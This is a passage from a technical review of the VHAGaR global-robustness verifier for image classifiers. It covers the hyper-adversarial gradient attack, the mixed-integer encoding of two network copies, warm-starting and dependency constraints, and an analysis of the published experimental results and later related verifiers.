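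Gradients can also be missing or misleading because of the network's design. Pintor and colleagues describe attacks that fail because a component has no usable derivative or because the network adds randomness to its calculations. An attacker can often replace such a component with a smoother approximation, and deal with the randomness by averaging over many runs. Neither should be a major problem for the plain ReLU networks in the VHAGaR experiments, but both could arise with other classifiers.

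Some attacks fail for simpler reasons. Pintor and colleagues cite two defence evaluations that ran PGD for only 7 and 10 steps, too few for the attack to converge. They also found that the PGD versions in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search even when that point had failed and an earlier one had succeeded.

The hyper-adversarial attack has a similar weakness because its pseudocode tests only the inputs' final positions. Inputs hover around the point where t wins by τ, and a large step can carry them across the decision boundary. With steps of 0.1 in the two-pixel example, b would eventually alternate between 0.4, where "dark" wins, and 0.5, where the two classes tie, so whether the input counted would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even. Pintor and colleagues recommend that single-input attacks keep the best success found at any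 step, and this would work here too. It would add almost no computation, because the search already calculates both confidences at every step.

### A total that hides the best input

The lower bound depends only on the best input, but the loss is a sum over all of them. The inputs share no variables, so improving the others does not make the best one worse. But the total can be a misleading guide to when to stop the search. Suppose 9,999 inputs have settled at a confidence of 5 and the last one is still rising by 0.01 per step. The total is about 50,000 and barely changes, so a rule that stops the search when the total levels off would end it too early.

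The total is also a poor way to compare two searches. Three inputs with final confidences of 2, 2 and 2 add up to 6, while 5, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 5.8, yet the second set gives a much better lower bound if all the inputs are non-robust. The attack also gives every input the same amount of computing, even the unpromising ones. A search could instead drop the weakest inputs partway through and use the time to try new starting points near the strongest ones, but this might lose some of the variety that the hyper-input provides.

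### Perturbations that move in whole steps

Gradients work well for perturbations whose amounts vary continuously, such as brightness. Some of VHAGaR's perturbations use whole numbers, including translation, which shifts an image by a number of pixels, and occlusion, when the square's position or size can vary. Without interpolation, no image exists between a one-pixel shift and a two-pixel shift, so the gradient with respect to the shift is undefined. The pseudocode has no separate step for whole-number amounts.

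When a perturbation has only a few possible settings, the attack could run once for each and keep the highest result. For example, a shift of one to three pixels in each of two directions gives nine combinations, and a square whose corner can occupy any of five rows and five columns gives 25. In each run, the perturbation would be fixed, and the attack would need the gradient only to change the input.

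Interpolation makes the amounts continuous, but that may not help a gradient search much. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) describes gradient attacks that chose how far to rotate and shift a given image. They did much worse than other methods because the loss had many low peaks. On MNIST, the loss had fewer peaks but large flat regions. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid search finds more of the damaging transformations. Its default grid combines five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 775 variants of each image. For a hyper-input of 10,000 images, each check of the grid would take 7.75 million network runs. The problem does not yet arise for rotation in VHAGaR, which accepts only a single fixed angle.

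### Why a failed search cannot make the bound false

All these failures make the lower bound lower than it could have been. If the two-pixel search never moved from the first input, it would still return 1.4, and the classifier really is non-robust at that confidence. The loss, the weight and the gradients determine which inputs the search reaches, but the proof consists only of the final check on the input and its perturbed copy.

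A low result is therefore not evidence that the true bound is low. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) introduced a benchmark for catching verifiers that wrongly claim a proof. Its developers inserted inputs that break the property under test and tried to hide them from ordinary attacks. Networks can evidently contain failures that a standard gradient search is unlikely to find.

The final check must use the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that a network's output can depend on the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic. They misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect these details and behave differently in different environments. An input that changes class in the software used for the search might not do so on another processor or at lower precision. Running the input and its perturbed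 copy through the deployed network shows whether the class changes in that environment.

The cap τ partly protects against this. In the two-pixel example, "dark" wins by 0.08 on the best input, which is far more than an ordinary rounding error. With a tiny cap, a change in the arithmetic could erase the win. A larger cap makes the found input more dependable but lowers the network's confidence on it. Saving the image in an ordinary file also changes it slightly, because each pixel is rounded to one of 256 brightness levels. The rounded image needs its own check, and the lower bound is then the network's confidence on that image.

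## Passing the found bound to an exact solver

The hyper-adversarial attack gives only a lower limit on the minimal globally robust bound. If it shows that the bound is at least 5, for example, the bound could still be 15. VHAGaR gets an upper limit from a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which some variables can take any value in a range and others only 0 or 1. A general-purpose solver runs until it finds the exact bound or runs out of time. The attack's result gives the solver a starting point and lets it skip part of the search.

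### Writing a network as constraints

A ReLU neuron first computes v, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and then outputs z = max(0, v). Only the second step isn't linear. For that step, VHAGaR uses an encoding from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which originally served to verify local robustness. Each ReLU gets a variable q, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. It also gets two fixed numbers, l and u, between which v must lie. Four constraints then define the output:

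- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z ≤ u · q
- z ≤ v − l · (1 − q)

The table shows their effect for l = −2 and u = 3.

| v | q | What the constraints require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | z is at least 1 and at most 1 | z = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | z is at least 1 and at most 0 | impossible |
| −1 | 1 | z is at least 0 and at most −1 | impossible |
| −1 | 0 | z is at least 0 and at most 0 | z = 0 |

In both cases, only one value of q is possible, and it gives the correct output.

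VHAGaR finds l and u by minimizing and maximizing v for each neuron, subject to the constraints of the earlier layers. If l is zero or higher, the neuron is always active and z = v. If u is zero or lower, z is always 0. Neurons in these two cases don't need a q, so tight limits make the program smaller. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, the running time of the 2017 verifier grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that can be active or inactive.

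### Two copies of the network

In a local robustness problem, the original image is known, so only its perturbed version needs variables. In Problem 2, both images are unknown. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore include the network twice, once for the input x and once for its perturbed version x′. The two copies have the same weights, but each neuron has its own v, z and q in each copy. For a class c and a target class t, the program is:

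maximize δ, subject to:

1. D(x)_c − D(x)_k ≥ δ for every class k other than c
2. D(x′)_t − D(x′)_k > 0 for every class k other than t
3. x′ is the result of an allowed perturbation of x
4. the weighted sums and the four ReLU constraints hold in both copies
5. δ ≥ the attack's bound

Class confidence contains a maximum over the other classes, which isn't linear. But if the score for c exceeds the highest other score by δ, it exceeds every other score by at least δ, so the first line can compare c with each other class separately. With ten classes, the first two lines each represent nine linear constraints.

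If one copy of the network needs n binary variables, they have 2^n possible combinations, and the variables for two copies have 2^(2n). For a network with 20 ReLUs, like the smallest one in the VHAGaR experiments, the number of combinations rises from about one million for one copy to about 1.1 trillion for two. This is the worst case, and solvers usually rule out most combinations without examining them individually.

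The global problem is also harder because its pixels can vary more. A local problem confines each pixel to a narrow range, so many ReLUs are always active or always inactive. In Problem 2, every pixel of x can take any value from 0 to 1, so fewer ReLUs stay in one state and more need a q.

### Discarding branches with the attack's bound

MIP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every q take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Its answer may be too high, because the relaxed problem allows every solution the original allows and more. For the neuron in the table, v = 1 should give an output of 1, but the relaxed constraints allow outputs up to 1.8, reached at q = 0.6.

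The solver then picks one variable and splits the problem into two branches, with q = 0 in one and q = 1 in the other. It solves the relaxed problem again in each, which gives an upper limit on δ for that branch. Suppose the attack has found a non-robust input with a confidence of 5:

| Branch | Upper limit on δ | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 14 | splits on q₁ |
| q₁ = 0 | 4 | discards the branch |
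| q₁ = 1 | 11 | splits on q₂ |
| q₁ = 1, q₂ = 0 | 8 | keeps the branch for later |
| q₁ = 1, q₂ = 1 | 3 | discards the branch |

The solver can discard the branches with limits of 4 and 3 because nothing in them can reach 5. Without the attack, it would have to keep them until it found its own non-robust input with high enough confidence.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give an example using the tiny network on which they demonstrate the attack. It has four ReLUs in its first layer and two in its second, so the two copies of the network have 12 binary variables and 4,096 combinations of values. The attack finds a bound of 2. If all four first-layer neurons are inactive for the unperturbed image, the second layer receives only zeros, so the confidence is the same for every such image, and it is below 2. This bound therefore eliminates all 256 combinations of this kind at once.

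Adding the bound is sound because it excludes only solutions worse than a known one. An input with a confidence of 5 and a perturbation that turns it into t satisfies the first four lines of the program with δ = 5. The maximum is therefore at least 5, so the fifth line cannot exclude it. If a poor attack finds only 1, the constraint is still true but eliminates fewer branches. If the attack finds nothing, it returns 0, and the constraint does not help.

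However, the bound must come from an input that is actually non-robust. In the two-pixel example, where the true bound is 3, if the attack wrongly reported 3.4 from a robust input, the program would have no solution and the solver would wrongly conclude that no non-robust input exists. A rounding error could have the same effect if the attack had found the best input but reported its confidence as slightly too high. Subtracting a small margin from the attack's bound would prevent this rounding failure.

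### Stopping early with an interval

In the table above, the only branch left has an upper limit of 8, and the attack has found a non-robust input with confidence 5. If the solver stops there, the true bound lies between 5 and 8. VHAGaR's solver, Gurobi, can return such an interval at any time. The lower end is the highest confidence known for a non-robust input, and the upper end is the highest limit among the remaining branches. More time can only narrow the interval, and the result is exact when the two ends meet.

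If the attack has already found the most confident non-robust input, the solver can't raise the lower bound any further. It spends all its remaining time proving that no branch contains a more confident one. This proof can take much longer than the attack, and a better attack would not remove the need for it.

VHAGaR solves a separate program for each target class in parallel, with a three-hour limit in the experiments. It then combines the resulting intervals and adds the numerical precision Δ to both ends to get an interval for the minimal globally robust bound.

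The verifier of Athavale and colleagues takes a confidence level from the user and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", so a run that times out doesn't narrow the range of possible bounds.

### Hints from the successful inputs

The attack also gives the solver hints, which are starting values for some of the 0/1 variables. VHAGaR runs every successful input and its perturbed copy through the network and records which neurons are active. The hint for a neuron's q is 1 if the neuron is active for more than 95% of the successful inputs, and 0 if it is inactive for more than 95% of them. Otherwise there is no hint. For example, with 1,000 successful inputs, a neuron active for 970 of them gets a hint of 1, and one active for 600 gets none. VHAGaR counts the perturbed copies separately, so the same neuron can have different hints in the two copies of the network.

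In the tiny network, all 12 hints are 1, which matches the best solution. In general, hints can be wrong. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use a majority vote so that the search does not depend too much on any single input, but the vote gives every successful input equal weight. If 960 inputs are stuck at a confidence of 3 and 40 have reached 9, the hints mostly reflect the 960 with lower confidence.

The only harm from a poor hint is a slower search, because a hint is not a constraint. The solver may start in an unpromising part of the search space, but it can still change every hinted value, and it discards a branch only when the branch's upper limit is too low.

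Reusing other information from an earlier search can be riskier. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, studied solvers that start from the search tree and extra constraints of a similar problem already solved. If the new perturbation range lies inside the old one, all of this information remains valid. If the range is wider, an old constraint may no longer hold, and the solver may have to reopen branches it had discarded. If the network has changed, the solver can keep the shape of the tree but has to recompute the constraints. Reuse saved time in most cases and solved some problems that had timed out before. But Bosman and colleagues tested it only for local robustness, with an open-source solver that nobody had compared with leading ones on this task.

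### Constraints that link the two copies

The perturbed image is closely related to the original, so many combinations of active and inactive neurons in the two copies of the network can't occur together. VHAGaR adds constraints that rule some of them out. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a perturbation that blackens the top-left pixel of a four-by-four image, in a network whose four first-layer neurons each read a different two-by-two block.

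Three of these neurons take input only from unchanged pixels, so their outputs are the same in both copies. The fourth has a positive weight on the top-left pixel. Blackening the pixel can lower this neuron's output but never raise it, so the neuron cannot be inactive for the original image and active for the perturbed one. The fourth neuron's output has a weight of 1 in one second-layer neuron, whose output can therefore only fall, and a weight of −1 in the other, whose output can only rise.

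| Neuron | Original output z and perturbed output z′ | Allowed combinations of the two q's |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, each of the three unaffected neurons | z = z′ | 2 of 4 |
| First layer, top-left neuron | z ≥ z′ | 3 of 4 |
| Second layer, weight 1 | z ≥ z′ | 3 of 4 |
| Second layer, weight −1 | z ≤ z′ | 3 of 4 |

The three equalities effectively remove three variables. Together with the inequalities, they reduce the number of combinations from 4,096 to 2³ · 3³ = 216.

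VHAGaR carries these relations forward from one layer to the next. If every change in a neuron's inputs pushes its weighted sum the same way, the sum must change in that direction. If some push it up and others push it down, VHAGaR can compare the neuron's ranges in the two copies. If the ranges do not settle the direction, it may solve a small optimization problem for the largest or smallest possible difference, stopping as soon as the sign is clear. To save time, it solves these problems only for matching neurons. All these relations follow from the network and the perturbation, so adding them does not change the answer, and missing one only slows the search.

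The available relations depend on the perturbation. When an image shifts by one pixel, VHAGaR pairs each neuron with a neighbour instead of its own counterpart. For brightness, it treats brightening and darkening separately, because each changes all pixels in one direction. It then predicts the change in each first-layer neuron from the sum of its weights. With weights of 2 and −1, brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises the neuron's weighted input by 0.1. This prediction is valid only when no pixel is clipped. If the first pixel is already white, clipping keeps it at 1 and the weighted input falls by 0.1. L-infinity perturbations have no fixed direction, because they can raise some pixels and lower others.

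Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's 2025 privacy system, LUCID, also limits the difference between matching neurons. When the difference is small, LUCID can drop the 0/1 variable in one copy and use looser linear constraints, because the matching neuron in the other copy keeps the value nearly correct. In a small example with an exact answer of 0.21, dropping the variables of two neurons raised the result to 0.24, but dropping only the variable of the neuron whose difference was at most 0.02 left it at 0.21.

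*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABRE, a verifier that builds the branches themselves from these differences. It splits the problem according to whether a neuron's value rises or falls between the copies, rather than whether the neuron is active. SABRE proves limits on output variation, but it can fail to prove a limit that is true, so it doesn't replace the exact search for the most confident non-robust input.

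### Other verifiers that use attacks

Researchers had combined attacks with exact solvers before VHAGaR, mainly to study one image at a time. In 2021, *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, introduced Agrify, which looks for the smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes an image's class. PGD first finds a perturbation that changes the class. The smallest one can't be larger than this, so the solver only has to search up to that size. The attack gives an upper bound here because the problem is a minimization.

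The smaller search range tightens l and u for every neuron. In one of Agrify's examples, the input is (−2, 0, 3), and PGD finds a successful perturbation that changes no value by more than 1. One neuron computes the first value minus twice the second minus the third. Within this range, its sum lies between −9 and −1, so the neuron is always inactive and needs no 0/1 variable. If PGD had found only a perturbation of size 2, the sum could lie anywhere from −13 to 3, and the neuron would need a variable.

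Zhu and colleagues compared Agrify with MIPVerify, the 2017 verifier on which VHAGaR is also built. On a 500-ReLU network trained to resist attacks, Agrify took 17 minutes to process 98 MNIST images, while MIPVerify took about ten hours. On three ordinary networks, Agrify was about three to seven times as fast as MIPVerify. Part of this speedup may come from a faster method of computing l and u, which Zhu and colleagues took from earlier verifiers. Another verifier, Venus, was at least four times as fast as Agrify on the ordinary networks, but it only checks whether a perturbation of a given size can succeed, without searching for the smallest one. Some of the perturbed images Venus returned did not change the class, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to rounding errors. Such errors are easy to detect by running the network on the image, but much harder to notice in a proof that no such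 image exists.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger search than PGD. Its verifier takes one image and searches for the permitted change that most reduces the lead of the correct class over a chosen rival. It writes each ReLU's input v as p − r, where p and r are at least zero and their product is zero, so p is exactly max(0, v). This lets a nonlinear solver look for good solutions without 0/1 variables. Every solution it finds gives an upper bound on the smallest lead, and a separate method proves lower bounds.

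Li and colleagues tested PGD and E-Globe on 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03. They counted an upper bound for 42% of the images with PGD and 100% with E-Globe. The average distance from the exact minimum was 0.204 for PGD and 0.003 for E-Globe. The 42% figure understates how often PGD gives a bound, because they counted none when PGD failed to change the class. A failed attempt still gives a valid upper bound on the smallest lead, although often a loose one.

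E-Globe also records which neurons are active in its best solution and uses this pattern to choose the next split, much as VHAGaR uses hints. It stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance ε and returns the interval between them. Li and colleagues call this "ε-global" verification, where "global" refers to the global rather than a local optimum of a single optimization problem. That problem covers only the permitted changes to one image, so E-Globe's interval does not bound the network's robustness on other inputs.

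## Measured gains over attacks on fixed inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR in 2024 against methods that keep their inputs fixed. VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times as high as those from 70,000 collected images. The published bounds come from the hyper-adversarial attack and the exact solver together, and the solver can also choose any input, so the gain is not due to the attack alone. A smaller experiment without the attack shows its contribution more clearly.

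### Networks, perturbations and baselines

The main experiments used six ReLU networks. Four classify MNIST digits and have 20, 100, 550 and 2,077 neurons. The fifth has 550 neurons and classifies Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The sixth has 664 neurons and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers trained the 100-neuron network on images perturbed by PGD and used ordinary training for the others.

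The VHAGaR experiments covered seven kinds of perturbation: L-infinity, brightness, contrast, occlusion, patches, translation and rotation. Contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor. With a patch, an attacker can change each pixel in a small square separately. The main results cover 50 combinations of network and perturbation, but those for CIFAR-10 include only occlusion and patches. VHAGaR's solver ran for up to three hours on each pair of original and target classes, on a server with two 64-core processors and eight A100 graphics processors.

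The results are averages over the class pairs, expressed as percentages of the highest confidence the network gives the original class for any input. This maximum is 3.3 for the 100-neuron network and 147 for the largest network, so the raw bounds would be hard to compare.

Two of the three baselines sampled images. Dataset sampling checked 70,000 collected images and kept the highest confidence at which a perturbation changed the class. Random sampling checked 70,000 random images and returned an average over them instead of the highest value. When a perturbation had only a few possible settings, such as a black square in a fixed place, both methods tried every setting. For continuous perturbations such as brightness, they used the verifier VeeP.

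The third baseline, Marabou, is a verifier that can decide whether a network is globally robust at a given confidence level. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran it in a binary search for the lowest level at which the network is robust. They could not include the twin-network verifiers of Wang and colleagues because the code was unavailable.

### The bounds after three hours

On average, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times those from dataset sampling, 25.6 times those from random sampling and 6.5 times Marabou's. VHAGaR ran 130.6 times as fast as Marabou, but sampling was 115.9 times as fast as VHAGaR. The table gives seven of the 50 results, as percentages of the highest possible confidence.

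| Network | Perturbation | Dataset sampling | Random sampling (average) | Marabou, lower bound | VHAGaR, interval | VHAGaR, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | L-infinity, up to 0.05 | 12 | 1.4 | 0 | 25–25 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Translation, 1 to 3 pixels each way | 25 | 1.0 | 0 | 99–99 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | L-infinity, up to 0.05 | 12 | 3.4 | 3 | 23–44 | 180 |
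| MNIST, 550 neurons | Black 5-by-5 square in a corner | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 9–9 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | L-infinity, up to 0.05 | 16 | 6.1 | 7 | 30–59 | 178 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Translation, 1 to 3 pixels each way | 17 | 0.9 | 90 | 92–94 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Patch of up to 9 by 9 pixels at the centre | 8 | 1.3 | 1 | 51–62 | 63 |

In 37 of the 50 tests, VHAGaR's interval was at most one percentage point wide. The widest ran from 17% to 52%, for brightening Fashion-MNIST images by up to 0.1. A larger network was not always harder to analyse. Under the same L-infinity limit, VHAGaR took five minutes to find the bound for the 2,077-neuron MNIST network, but after three hours its interval for the 550-neuron network was still 21 points wide.

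Translation produced some of the largest gains. Dataset sampling tried all nine possible shifts of each collected image. On the largest network, the most confident non-robust image it found was at 25%, while VHAGaR found non-robust inputs at 99%.

Another test compared two 100-neuron MNIST networks, one trained with PGD and one without. For brightening by up to 0.25, the bound was between 37% and 38% for the PGD-trained network and between 54% and 55% for the ordinary one. For brightening by up to 0.1, the bounds were 22% for the PGD-trained network and 36% for the ordinary one. Hu and colleagues concluded in 2019 that training a network to resist single-input attacks gives it little protection against searches that move the input. PGD training seems to have helped in this test, although one pair of networks is weak evidence.

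### Typical gains are smaller than the averages

Two extreme tests account for much of the 9.2-fold average. VHAGaR's lower bound was 133 times as high as dataset sampling's in one and 85 times as high in the other. Without them, the average falls to about 4.7. The median is just under 4. In two other tests, dataset sampling's result rounded to zero, so they have no ratio.

All four of these tests blacken a square in the corner of an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image. The corners are nearly always black already, so the perturbation changes little or nothing in the collected images. VHAGaR can brighten the corner before applying the perturbation. Its bound is correct for the whole input space, but the high ratio mostly reflects how unusual an image with a bright corner is.

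The 25.6-fold gain over random sampling compares the highest confidence that VHAGaR found with an average over random images. The most confident non-robust image among the 70,000 would have been a better baseline, and the gain over it would have been smaller.

Marabou's lower bounds varied greatly between networks. On Fashion-MNIST, most came fairly close to VHAGaR's. For translation, for example, Marabou's bound was 90% and VHAGaR's was 92%. On the largest MNIST network, many of Marabou's lower bounds were zero. VHAGaR's upper bounds were 13.1 times as tight on average, but Marabou's were uninformative because they exceeded the trivial limit of 100% in every test.

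### How much the attack adds to the solver

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen repeated six tests on two MNIST networks with parts of VHAGaR switched off to measure what each part contributes. One version kept the dependency constraints, which link the two copies of the network, but not the attack. Another had neither and solved the plain mixed-integer program.

They recorded the solver's first lower bound above zero and its final one. The next table adds the dataset sampling results for the same perturbations. All bounds are percentages of the highest possible confidence.

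| Network and perturbation | Dataset sampling | First bound, no attack | First bound, with attack | Final bound | Minutes, no attack | Minutes, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, brightness up to 1 | 17 | 30 | 39 | 48 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 neurons, brightness up to 0.1 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 18 | 9.2 |
| 550 neurons, brightness up to 1 | 8 | 31 | 36 | 44 | 53 | 44 |
| 550 neurons, black 3-by-3 square at the centre | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
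| 550 neurons, patch of up to 3 by 3 pixels at the centre | 6 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 550 neurons, translation by 3 pixels each way | not tested | 67 | 90 | 93 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The final bounds in the six tests were the same with and without the attack. The attack only made the solver finish sooner, by a factor of 1.7 on average. It might change the final bound in harder tests that still have a wide interval after three hours, but none of these six did.

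With the attack, the first bound was on average 1.2 times as high, and the solver found it 6.7 times as fast. This bound was close to the final one for translation (90% compared with 93%) but less than half of it for the small patch (6% compared with 13%). These bounds come from the solver's first solution, which must be at least as good as the attack's result and may be better, because the solver receives the attack's lower bound as a constraint. In the first test, for example, the attack itself may have found less than 39%.

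Even without the attack, the solver's first bound was far above the dataset sampling result in four of the five tests with both figures. Much of the gain over fixed inputs therefore comes from choosing the input freely, which does not require a gradient search. In the patch test, the first bound with the attack was no higher than the 6% from dataset sampling.

VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the plain mixed-integer program, but most of that gain comes from the dependency constraints, which alone give an average speedup of about 68. Each figure is the average of six ratios. For VHAGaR, four of the ratios are between about 2 and 5, and the other two, for the black square and the patch, are about 200 and 257. In those two tests, the plain program ran out of time after three hours, while the program with the dependency constraints but no attack took 0.9 minutes on each.

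The attack and the other preparation together take less than two minutes, but the published time for the whole translation test is 0.1 minutes, so the published times may cover only the solver. If so, running the attack could take longer than the 0.2 minutes it saved on the two easiest tests.

### What a fairer comparison would need

Both sampling methods keep every input fixed, so the experiments do not compare the hyper-adversarial attack with other ways of moving the input. Hu and colleagues' 2019 alternating attack would have been a natural comparison under L-infinity. It could have started from the same 10,000 images and returned the highest confidence among the non-robust inputs it found.

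The methods also used very different amounts of computing time. Dataset sampling took between six seconds and about three minutes, while VHAGaR often took much longer. Given 116 times as long, random sampling could have checked about eight million images instead of 70,000. Dataset sampling had no more images to check, but it could have used the extra time to attack each one more strongly, with many restarts.

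For fixed black squares and translations, dataset sampling had already tried every setting, so a stronger attack would have made no difference. In these cases, the whole gap between dataset sampling and VHAGaR comes from the choice of inputs.

Under L-infinity, the baseline may have missed non-robust images, so a stronger attack might have improved its result. VeeP's developers designed it for perturbations such as brightness, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give no details of how they used it here. Stronger searches of single images now exist, such as E-Globe by Li and colleagues. On the largest MNIST network, a perfect attack on the 70,000 images might have raised the result from 12%, but not above 25%, the exact bound for all inputs.

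The experiments also leave the design of the attack largely untested. They don't show whether starting from inputs with a wide range of confidences works better than starting from random images, or whether the adaptive weight works better than a fixed one. They all used 10,000 starting inputs, so they also don't show how that number affects the result. Comparing the attack's lower bounds before the solver uses them would answer all three questions with little computation.

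Finally, the main results come from one trained network of each design, so they don't show how much the global bounds vary with the random seed. The bounds may vary as much as Le and Cao's local results did.

### Three contradictory results

Marabou's and VHAGaR's results contradict each other in one of the main tests, which uses a patch of up to three by three pixels at the centre of the image on the 550-neuron MNIST network. Marabou's lower bound is 24%, but VHAGaR's exact value is 13%.

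The additional results contain two more contradictions on the same network. For a black three-by-three square at the centre, Marabou's lower bound is 17%, while VHAGaR's upper bound is 9%. For a patch of up to five by five pixels in a corner, the bounds are 33% and 11%. The researchers do not comment on any of the three contradictions.

Marabou may have reported some inputs as non-robust that are actually robust. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues found that an older tool built on Marabou often reported counterexamples to global robustness where their own verifier, TwoSafe, had proved that none existed. They inspected these counterexamples by hand and found that all of them were false. However, they blamed the older tool's rough approximation of softmax probabilities, and VHAGaR's definition of class confidence doesn't use softmax.

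The error could also be in VHAGaR. The six-test experiment does not rule this out, because both versions that reached the low upper bounds used the same dependency constraints. A mistake in those constraints could have excluded real non-robust inputs from both. Without the constraints, the upper bounds after three hours were 34% for the central patch and 24% for the central black square, which are consistent with Marabou's lower bounds of 24% and 17%.

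Alternatively, the two averages may cover different class pairs, perhaps because some runs failed. Anyone with the inputs that Marabou returned could settle the matter by running them and their perturbed copies through the network.

If VHAGaR's constraints contained a mistake, its lower bounds would still be valid, but some would be less impressive because the true bound would be higher than the result VHAGaR reports as exact.

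### Bounds compared with the confidence of real images

A bound has little practical use if no real image's confidence exceeds it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore divided VHAGaR's upper bound by the highest confidence of any image in the dataset. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 3.1 and averaged 0.9, or 0.69 without translation and rotation.

When the ratio is below 1, at least one collected image is confident enough for the guarantee to cover it. On the largest MNIST network, for example, the most confident collected image has 42% of the highest possible confidence. The bound for L-infinity changes of up to 0.05 is 25%, so every image above 25% is proven robust to such changes. The published results do not include the number of collected images above the bound, so a ratio of 0.9 could mean that the guarantee covers only a handful.

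In 19 of the 50 tests, VHAGaR's average upper bound was higher than the network's highest confidence on any image in the dataset, so a user who trusted only answers above that bound would typically reject every image in the dataset. In 15 of those 19 tests, the lower bound was also higher, so the network was typically more confident on the non-robust inputs VHAGaR found than on any real image in the dataset.

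The ratio does not measure whether the inputs found look like real images, and a bound within the dataset's range may still come from noise. In these experiments, only the lower bounds from dataset sampling certainly apply to realistic images, and they are much lower than the others. In the L-infinity example above, the highest confidence at which dataset sampling found a non-robust image was 12%. Realistic images that nobody has collected could be non-robust at up to 25% confidence, but the experiments do not show whether any are.

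The results for rotation suggest that unnatural inputs account for some of the highest bounds. A one-degree rotation is barely visible, yet its bound on the 550-neuron MNIST network is between 71% and 74%. The most confident collected image has a confidence of 30%, and dataset sampling found non-robust images only up to 8% confidence. The researchers call such high bounds counterintuitive and cite them as a reason to compute global bounds.

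A likely explanation is that the inputs contain fine patterns that no digit has. A one-degree turn moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about a quarter of a pixel, and interpolation mixes neighbouring pixels. This hardly affects a broad pen stroke, but it can noticeably change a pattern in which bright and dark pixels alternate. Pictures of the inputs would show whether this is the cause, but the published results do not include any.

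### Tests since 2024

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the VHAGaR experiments, although the code is public. Later work has examined related questions, mostly using other definitions or other kinds of network.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on networks with up to 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs. Earlier tests of the Marabou-based tool used networks with at most 15 ReLUs, while VHAGaR's largest network had 2,077 neurons and 784 inputs. The team did not compare TwoSafe with VHAGaR, which addresses a somewhat different problem. They note that global robustness has no standard set of benchmark networks, which makes it hard to compare results from different groups. TwoSafe concentrates on proofs, and the team leaves a dedicated search for counterexamples to future work.

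*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at least comparable in size to VHAGaR's. The researchers trained these networks for global robustness and measured the share of test images that a network classified correctly and the certifier could prove robust. This share does not measure a network's highest confidence on a non-robust input, so it cannot be used to confirm or correct VHAGaR's bounds.

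The closest later experiment, in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), uses networks built from logic gates, which a solver for true-or-false formulas can analyse directly. The solver looks for a pair of inputs that breaks global robustness at a given confidence threshold, and a binary search finds the lowest safe threshold to within 0.05. The experiment uses only this exact solver, so it does not test whether a gradient attack on many moving inputs would help.

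## 2024 to 2026: confidence required before the perturbation, or before and after

VHAGaR counts a failure whenever the network is confident about an input and an allowed perturbation changes its class, even if the network has very low confidence in the new class. Many systems pass low-confidence answers to a person, so such a change may do no harm. Researchers' definitions of global robustness differ on whether to count these cases. The choice determines what a search has to look for and can change the resulting bound considerably.

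### A threshold on the unperturbed input

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measured confidence by the softmax probability of the network's answer. Call this probability p(x) for an input x. A network is globally robust at a threshold t if the following holds for every x and every permitted variant x′:

if p(x) > t, then x and x′ get the same class

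This definition is asymmetric, because x must pass the threshold but x′ need not. It resembles the condition of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, except that it uses one threshold for all classes and a probability in place of class confidence.

The same definition covers fairness if an input describes a person and the permitted change alters that person's ethnicity or gender while keeping the other entries nearly the same. A network is then fair at a confidence threshold if no such change alters an answer it gives with confidence above that threshold.

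Athavale and colleagues checked the definition by running two copies of the network in Marabou. For a small credit-risk network, a binary search accurate to 0.05 took 45 seconds to find the lowest safe confidence threshold, 0.75.

### From a probability to a gap between scores

Softmax contains exponentials, which solvers for piecewise-linear networks cannot handle, so verifiers replace the probability threshold with a condition on the class confidence g, the gap between the two highest scores.

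With n classes, the softmax probability of the answer is 1/(1 + S). Each losing class adds one term to S, which is e raised to the power of its score minus the winning score. The runner-up adds e^−g, and every other losing class adds at most that much. S therefore lies between e^−g and (n − 1)e^−g, which gives

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^−g) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−g)

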